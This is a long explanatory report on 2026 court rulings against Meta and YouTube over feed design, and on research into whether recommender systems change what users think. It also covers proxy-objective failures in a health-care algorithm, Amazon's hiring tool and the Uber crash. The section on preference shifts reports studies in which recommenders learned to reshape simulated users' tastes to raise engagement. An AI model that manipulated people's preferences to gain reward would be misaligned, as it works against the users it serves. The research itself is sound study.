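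The jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so the case depended on the design of the apps. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP lists algorithmic amplification of content among the features the plaintiffs attacked, but the jury did not rule on each feature separately.

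On 25 March 2026 the jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. They also found that Meta knew or should have known that the app was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that it had failed to give an adequate warning. They gave the same seven answers about YouTube on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

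Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, an Associated Press report, write that the jury determined the companies knew of the danger. The jury's answers on the form establish slightly less, that the companies knew or should have known. None of the seven questions covered whether Meta or YouTube had set out to addict children.

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions. Meta's share of the $6 million total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with Kaley on liability, one more than she needed.

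The punitive damages rest on a more serious finding. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the jurors found "clear and convincing evidence" that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Under California law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3294*, malice can mean despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety, as well as the everyday sense of wanting to hurt someone. A single tick covered all three, so the form doesn't show which the jurors had in mind.

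The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, states that the trial judge later upheld a finding of conscious disregard by Meta. That would mean Meta knew about a danger and carried on, which is much worse than carelessness but doesn't mean it wanted children to become ill.

Both companies reject the verdict. Meta argued at trial that Kaley's problems came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. It says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. According to its data, Kaley watched an average of about one minute a day of YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an infinite scroll. Kaley did not have to prove that the apps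 were the only or main cause of her problems. The verdict concerns one person, so it does not measure how much feeds harm teenagers in general.

A day earlier, a jury had reached its verdict in New Mexico's case against Meta, which was mainly about honesty. The state accused Meta of presenting its apps as safer than it knew them to be, given the risks of sexual exploitation and harm to young people's mental health. The jury found unfair, deceptive and unconscionable trade practices. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*, the jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. A company can mislead the public about a danger it never intended to create, so this verdict is better evidence of what Meta knew than of what it was trying to do.

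In August 2026, after a second, non-jury stage of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms was to maximise engagement, even where this damaged teenagers' health and safety. He ruled that the company had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million towards repairing the harm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports. Meta replied that it works hard to keep people safe and that the claims misrepresent the facts.

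A $25 billion order against Meta in New Mexico in October 2026 came in a separate case about statements to Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and hate speech, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

### Where the appeals stand

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the Los Angeles verdict or hold a new trial. Meta and Google had argued that Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech shielded them. She found substantial evidence that the apps' design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

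The appeal could depend on whether a court can separate design from content. An infinite scroll of blank pages would not addict anyone, which supports Meta's argument that the plaintiffs are trying to get around Section 230. But the same videos might do less harm if they stopped at the end of a page. Biedscheid faced this problem in New Mexico. He accepted that Meta had created addictive algorithms but concluded that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to ranking, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal both New Mexico decisions, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal over the August order to take "months, if not years".

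Los Angeles juries have had little further chance to consider the argument. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all of the companies. According to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026), a second Los Angeles trial had reached jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled at the start of November 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next trials to begin in March.

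### When a feed works as intended

People who worry about advanced AI often use feeds to illustrate how hard it is to specify goals. In their account, engineers built software to increase engagement, the software did so through outrage and compulsion, and the engineers ended up with a system they had not meant to build. If that happened with a simple target and a fairly simple model, a more capable system might do much worse.

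This account fails at its first step if the design is found to be deliberate. A company that wants people to spend more time in its app, rewards its software for keeping them there and adds autoplay has specified its goal successfully. Long hours of scrolling are then about equally probable whether goals are hard or easy to specify, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the hours are hardly evidence for either hypothesis.

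The rulings do not remove all of the evidence. They concern harm to young people and features that prolong use, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula boosted divisive posts even though its stated purpose was to bring friends and family closer. YouTube's clickbait before 2012 is also a fair example, because a click that ends in disappointment is of little use to anyone but the uploader. Both companies noticed that they had used a poor proxy for their goal and changed what their systems promoted, which shows that engineers can replace such a proxy when they want to.

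Defenders of the AI argument can also reply that a feed may serve its owner and still fail its users. If misalignment includes a conflict with what users want, such a feed is misaligned even if the company designed it that way. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it leads to a different remedy. If the company has decided to sacrifice users' interests, better methods of specifying goals would not help those users, and might even make the feed better at holding their attention. Laws, competition or a change in how the company makes money would be more likely to help.

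The weakened "bad for the world" model is probably the most instructive case for thinking about more powerful systems. Facebook could detect the harm and reduce it, but chose a weaker fix because the full one reduced use of the app. This is evidence of how companies behave when safety conflicts with their business interests, and it would still be relevant if every technical problem of specification were solved.

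### Written requests and chronological defaults

In October 2026, Meta announced a way for people to tell Facebook in ordinary language what they want to see. A section called "Your algorithm" lets users add and manage topics for their main feed and for Reels, Facebook's short videos. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. A language model interprets the written answer, and the recommendations change during the same session.

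Written requests give Meta information that watch time and clicks lack. A person can ask for fewer arguments about politics even though they always read them. Meta plans to combine these requests with what it already infers from likes, comments and viewing, but it has not published how much weight a request carries when it conflicts with someone's habits. Many people may also never write a request, which was the problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and surveys on YouTube.

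Teenagers in much of the United States will get a stronger option under a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general. Meta settled the federal case in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge has since approved the deal, which Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* puts at $17.1 billion with 29 states. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports that users under 18 in the participating states will be able to choose a feed without personalised ranking and turn off autoplay. They will also have a daily limit of two hours across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. The limit applies by default, but teenagers have to find and select the unranked feed themselves.

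Australia's government plans to change the default for feeds from algorithmic ranking to chronological order, though users could still choose algorithmic ranking, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. Meta and other companies object that people claim to prefer a chronological feed but engage less when they have one. Hutchinson replies that less time spent scrolling might be a good thing. Lower engagement can't show that chronological feeds are worse, because the dispute is over whether engagement is the right measure.

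Narayanan's better objection to chronological feeds is that people follow far more than they can read. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced ranking, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Sorting by time is also biased towards accounts that already have a large audience. Narayanan would prefer ranking systems with a target other than engagement, though hardly any large platform has tried one. If Australia goes ahead, the share of users who switch ranking back on, and the share who still have it on months later, will be better evidence of what people want from a feed than the minutes they spend on it.

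## Do recommender systems change what people think and want?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks will change its users, not just show them what they already like to click on. Murray quotes him in *Algorithms That Change Us*: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." If a system can predict what someone will click on, it can show them more of it and bring in more revenue. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that it is hard to imagine what a die-hard centrist would reliably click on. He argues that the algorithm therefore learns to modify users' minds to increase its own reward, and he links the result to the resurgence of fascism.

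Russell is right only if changing people helps a recommender system meet its objective, the system can change them in the direction that helps, and this has happened on real platforms. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### The next click and the clicks after it

Most feeds score each post by how the user is likely to respond to it. If a post would make someone angrier, and so more likely to click on angry posts next month, those later clicks don't count towards its score. The ranker may still change people as a side effect, but posts don't rank higher for changing them.

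Reinforcement learning can remove this limit. It trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole series of steps:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation and r₁ the reward from the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so when γ is 0, only the click on the current recommendation matters.

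Whether a system counts only the next click or all future clicks can change what it recommends, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user clicks on 10% of the gardening videos in their feed and always will. They click on only 8% of videos about a political scandal, but after ten such recommendations they would be interested enough to click on 15%. A system that counts only the next click keeps recommending gardening. One that counts all future clicks equally would get more clicks by recommending the scandal if the user is expected to stay for more than 14 recommendations. At 14, both choices yield 1.4 expected clicks, since 10 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.15 = 14 × 0.10.

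The long-horizon system gains here by giving the user a new interest. The same calculation holds even if that interest is neither extreme nor political. Russell must also assume that extreme interests benefit the system most.

### How selection can stand in for planning

Engineers can also create a long-term incentive by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. The incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would improve the score. It is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. Even when the incentive is revealed, the system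 may not pursue it, perhaps because the necessary pattern is too hard to learn.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so the program was supposed to ignore the next round and defect. Ordinary training almost always produced a program that defected.

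They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though none of them had an objective that included future rewards. A learner that happened to have cooperated in the previous round scored higher when the method compared results, so the method copied it. Even without this selection, short-sighted objectives did not always prevent cooperation. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another common method, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, because it usually repeated its last move and so associated cooperating with the points it had earned by cooperating earlier.

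The researchers also built a toy news feed in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. The audience also narrowed, typically to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. If unpredictable users leave, a feed can end up with a more predictable audience without changing anyone's mind. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence only that population-based training can make it worse. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own past influence, worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

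A company that tests many versions of a ranker and chooses whichever keeps users longest does something similar, even if every version predicts only the next click. The analogy is reasonable, but a company compares far fewer versions, and its tests may end before any slow change in users improves the results.

### Simulated users with movable tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users whose tastes could change. The researchers made users with certain tastes behave less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. They then calculated how much users would have valued the items they chose if they had kept their initial tastes, and if they had developed the tastes that random recommendations would have produced.

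| Recommender | Engagement | Value under original tastes | Value under tastes formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes until they chose things they would have found worthless at the start. The short-sighted one pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty removed most of the shift and reduced engagement by about 30%. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) had already reported that a standard Q-learning algorithm learned to alter simulated users' preferences.

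These simulations show that the incentive exists and that standard methods can find it. They can't show how often this happens outside a simulation, because the researchers decided how users' tastes would change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive. They also write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell co-wrote the paper, and three years earlier his book had described such influence as a fact.

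The penalty also depends on a debatable idea of which changes are harmless. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that some people are glad when a recommendation changes their tastes. Someone who discovers chess through a video may be happy to have taken it up, but a system that penalises departures from their old tastes would treat the change as harm. The paper argues that designers can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning users' meta-preferences, meaning what they would like their preferences to be.

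### Long-term rewards on real platforms

Some companies now deliberately reward long-term results. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest uses on several parts of its platform. It rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions or get people using Pinterest for something beyond their established interests. The system balances these predicted benefits against immediate engagement, and in live tests, users came back more. Pinterest therefore has an incentive to change what its users do. But many users would welcome new interests, and broadening people's interests is nearly the opposite of making them predictable.

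Retraining a recommender on a brief change in behaviour can make that change last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and showed them more of some categories of content. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. It is unclear whether this changed people's tastes or only uncovered tastes the system had not detected, and the paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to discover hidden preferences.

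Even a system trained by reinforcement learning may not plan in the way Russell describes. The point came up in the comments on *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 essay by Vendrov and Nixon which proposed that people who want to do good should work on improving recommenders. One side argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that most systems trained this way are better described as repeating what worked in the past, with a few very large game-playing systems as possible exceptions. If he is right, a recommender could still gradually come to change its users, but only through actions that it had already happened to try and that had visibly improved its results.

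### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

The strongest evidence from real platforms is about what feeds show. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

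The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also expressed more partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how much the ratings ordinarily vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a tweet 0.24 standard deviations above the chronological feed's average would rate higher than about 59% of that feed. Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

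Many earlier studies had found only that angry posts get more engagement, which might just mean that people follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues compared each person's feed with recent posts from accounts that person followed, so the choice of accounts does not explain the difference. Separate ratings of the tweets by GPT-4 gave similar results. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they looked at only the top of the feed.

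Auditors cannot control a company's algorithm, so William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues built their own on Bluesky, a social network whose open design allows outsiders to do this. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of very frequent and toxic posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it.

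People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Bluesky's users lean left, but the experiment shows that ranking by engagement can change people's perceptions in this way even when a platform's owner has no political intention.

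### What users say they would rather see

In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a chronological one. Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet from the two feeds, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. They said they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations.

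The researchers also reordered each person's tweets by these stated preferences, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets by the other side, and less hostile mostly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it could not show whether people would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

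In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, a Netflix employee who works on its recommender noted that people may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. They added that if recommending the documentaries made more people cancel their subscriptions, it would be unclear which choice expressed what those people really wanted. The Bluesky experiment suggests that this conflict between what people say they want and what they choose is not inevitable. After the election, users of the feed that held back extreme posters enjoyed the platform more than those on the engagement feed.

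A gap between what people click on and what they say they want is not evidence that the feed has changed them, because they may have had both inclinations before they joined. In the Twitter audit, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the algorithm selected, but they were reacting to individual tweets moments after seeing them.

### Turning the algorithm off, and turning it on

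During the 2020 US election, Meta and academics ran a much longer test, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. The researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content that people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists related experiments on Meta's platforms that also found no effect on polarisation. These experiments limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements.

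Everyone who moved to a chronological feed in these experiments had already spent time with the ranked one, so the results are weaker evidence than they seemed against the view that feeds shape opinion. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switches in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

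The table shows the effect of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who didn't switch. For the political questions, positive numbers mean more conservative answers or, on Ukraine, answers more favourable to the Kremlin.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
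| Investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any effects. The test of switching it off had three times as many participants as the test of switching it on, so a small sample is unlikely to explain this.

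Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% of posts to 11.3%. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts keep appearing in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people exposed to the algorithm than in those of people who were not.

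Both sets of results can therefore be true. If a feed has already led people to follow accounts they find persuasive, they still follow those accounts after it is turned off, and their opinions stay the same. Like the Meta study, the X experiment found no change in opinions when the ranked feed was turned off. This does not show that Facebook's feed had changed opinions earlier, because nobody in the Meta study switched a ranked feed on for the first time. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and content, so Facebook's algorithm may have had less political effect.

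The explanation is not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences left the results intact, but these people may also differ in ways that no survey captured. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little effect on Democrats. A summary by one of the researchers' universities, the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), suggests that opinions on current issues may shift in weeks while deeper political identities take much longer to change.

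The two experiments, like the companies' own trials, could not measure changes that reach every user at once, such as politicians and journalists writing more of the kinds of posts that spread, so both experiments may underestimate the total effect of ranking.

### Reordering posts to reduce hostility

Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and used a browser extension to rearrange its output. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days, they showed 1,256 users either more or fewer of these posts. Users felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer and colder when they saw more. Stray and colleagues put the effect at about 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The work appeared in *Science*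 in 2025.

Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer trial, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Participants saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that would appeal to both parties, and another added news from a range of reliable sources. Taken together, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as American polarisation rises in two and a half years on average. But on the researchers' broader index, the reduction was only 0.027 standard deviations.

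The changes led participants to spend slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The changes had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes.

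These trials are good evidence that the content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. The X experiment found no such effect, but the results are compatible. Researchers in these trials directly targeted hostile or constructive posts, whereas switching feeds on X changed news, entertainment and politics all at once. The trials don't show that the warmer feelings would last after the normal ranking returned.

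The small effects also suggest that changing people for profit would be hard for a recommender to learn. Researchers who deliberately chose the content moved feelings by one or two points. A system that learns from clicks would have to detect the resulting difference in behaviour weeks later, among everything else that affects what someone clicks on. Showing people what they already like gets clicks immediately and is much easier to learn. A platform with billions of users might still detect weak patterns, but the experiments give little reason to think that changing minds is the easiest way to get more clicks.

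### The dispute over radicalisation

Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through links from other sites and through their own subscriptions. Critics had claimed for years that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. In one of the studies, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) described the audience as already "resentful". Gauthier and colleagues also report that research on YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. Laboratory experiments with imitation platforms have been inconclusive, according to Stray and colleagues.

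This seriously weakens the claim that recommendations turn large numbers of moderate people into extremists, but it doesn't rule out some influence from YouTube's recommendations. A subscription may have started with a recommendation, just as the people who switched on X's algorithm went on to follow accounts it had promoted. YouTube also began to recommend fewer borderline videos in January 2019, so an audit of the later system can't establish what the earlier one did.

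Experiments on average users are also badly suited to finding rare harm. If a feed radicalised one user in a thousand, a sample of 4,965 would contain about five such people. They would barely affect the average, but a platform with a hundred million users would have 100,000 of them. This is a reason to study the people most at risk, though it isn't evidence that the harm exists.

Vendrov and Nixon listed political radicalisation among the side effects of recommender systems, along with damaged relationships and reduced cognitive capacity. Shah examined the four sources they linked to. Two were news articles, one was about what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about the effects of phones, which could just as easily be due to email. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative",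 but maintained that their main argument did not depend heavily on that evidence.

They were right to concede the point in 2021, and the concession still holds for radicalisation, but researchers have since published much better evidence on other parts of the question. The audit of Twitter and the Bluesky experiment support the claim that ranking by engagement promotes hostile political content. There is also support, from the X experiment and the reranking trials, for the claim that feeds can shift some political attitudes a little.

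### Would users become more predictable?

Researchers have tested Russell's mechanism less directly than the general idea that feeds influence people. The experiments measured attitudes, the accounts people followed and time spent, but not whether anyone's clicks became easier to predict. If the mechanism were at work on X, we would expect the algorithm to push people towards both political extremes and increase hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in only one direction and no change in hostility. Seven weeks may be too short for these effects to appear, so the result counts against Russell's account without refuting it.

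It is also doubtful that platforms would profit most from turning users into political extremists. X's algorithm raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts by 9.1 percentage points and that of political content by only 3.9. Someone who watches every video about a favourite football team is highly predictable but may have no extreme opinions. Platforms could check Russell's premise in their own records by comparing how accurately they predict the clicks of moderates, strong partisans and people who ignore politics. They could also follow new users for a year to see whether predictions improve because the system learns more about them or because the users change.

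## What do failures in health care, hiring and driving show about specification?

Outsiders usually have to guess which part of a chatbot or social media feed caused a failure, but they can be more exact about a system that has one narrow job and leaves good records. Researchers could compare a program's rankings of patients for extra care with the patients' actual health. Federal investigators could reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what an Uber test car's software did before the car killed a pedestrian. Amazon's recruiting tool is less well documented, but former insiders described specific faults.

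### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The program reached 70 million patients a year, according to slides about the study, which are hosted by the insurer SCAN Health Plan.

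The program gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores got help first. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people selected for help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

The disparity arose because the program predicted future health-care costs as a proxy for need, much as feeds use engagement as a proxy for what people want. Cost is an understandable choice because sick people generally cost more and costs are easy to count. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients.

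A health system can predict patients' costs perfectly and still help the wrong person. In an example with invented numbers, the system spends $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A and $1,200 on patients in group B, and it has two places in its extra-care programme.

| Patient | Group | Illnesses | Predicted and actual cost | Place if ranked by cost | Place if ranked by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
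| 1 | A | 5 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | 4 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| 3 | B | 6 | $7,200 | No | Yes |
| 4 | B | 3 | $3,600 | No | No |

Patient 3 is the sickest of the four and gets nothing. Someone in group B would need seven illnesses to outrank patient 2, who has four. The predictions already match the costs exactly, so an engineer comparing the two would find nothing wrong, and more data or a better learning algorithm would not help. The real program passed the same kind of check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, points out that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

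The data recorded spending accurately, but the objective failed because it relied on the false assumption that spending reflects illness equally well for everyone.

The remedy was to predict something closer to need. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper. The 2025 study compared three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and found that a sample of about 1,000 patients was enough to identify the least biased one. A new target can still have a milder form of the old flaw. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so a count of diagnosed conditions may underestimate how ill they are.

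Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But any program that predicts cost can make the same error if some of its patients get less care than they need.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants' CVs from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters). By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men (Recruiter, 2018, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*).

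Amazon's hiring tool penalised CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", according to passages of the Reuters report quoted by the blog Super Punch (2018). Amazon edited the software to treat particular terms as neutral, but this was unlikely to be enough, because many other words on a CV, like these verbs, hint at the writer's sex.

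In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that software which looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. That is probably right, but a shortage of women in the data would not necessarily cause the tool to penalise them. If it had learned which recruits later did their jobs well, even a few capable women would have counted in favour of similar applicants. Amazon has not published what the tool's star ratings were meant to predict. The data are the most likely source of the fault, but the objective may also have been wrong.

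The account comes from five unnamed people, and no outsider has tested the tool. Reports also differ on why Amazon gave it up. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated against women* says the company abandoned it by early 2017 because it could not rule out new forms of discrimination. The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) adds that the tool was returning results "almost at random", which would mean it also failed at its basic task. The story is decent evidence that a tool can learn such a bias from old CVs, but weak evidence about how large the penalty was or whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

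### The Uber crash in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

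Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
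|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
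| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in good time, but each time the software relabelled her, it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. When it kept a label long enough to use her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. It also had no built-in assumption that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

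These were faulty assumptions about the world, and Uber had reason to know that one of them was false. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people on the road.

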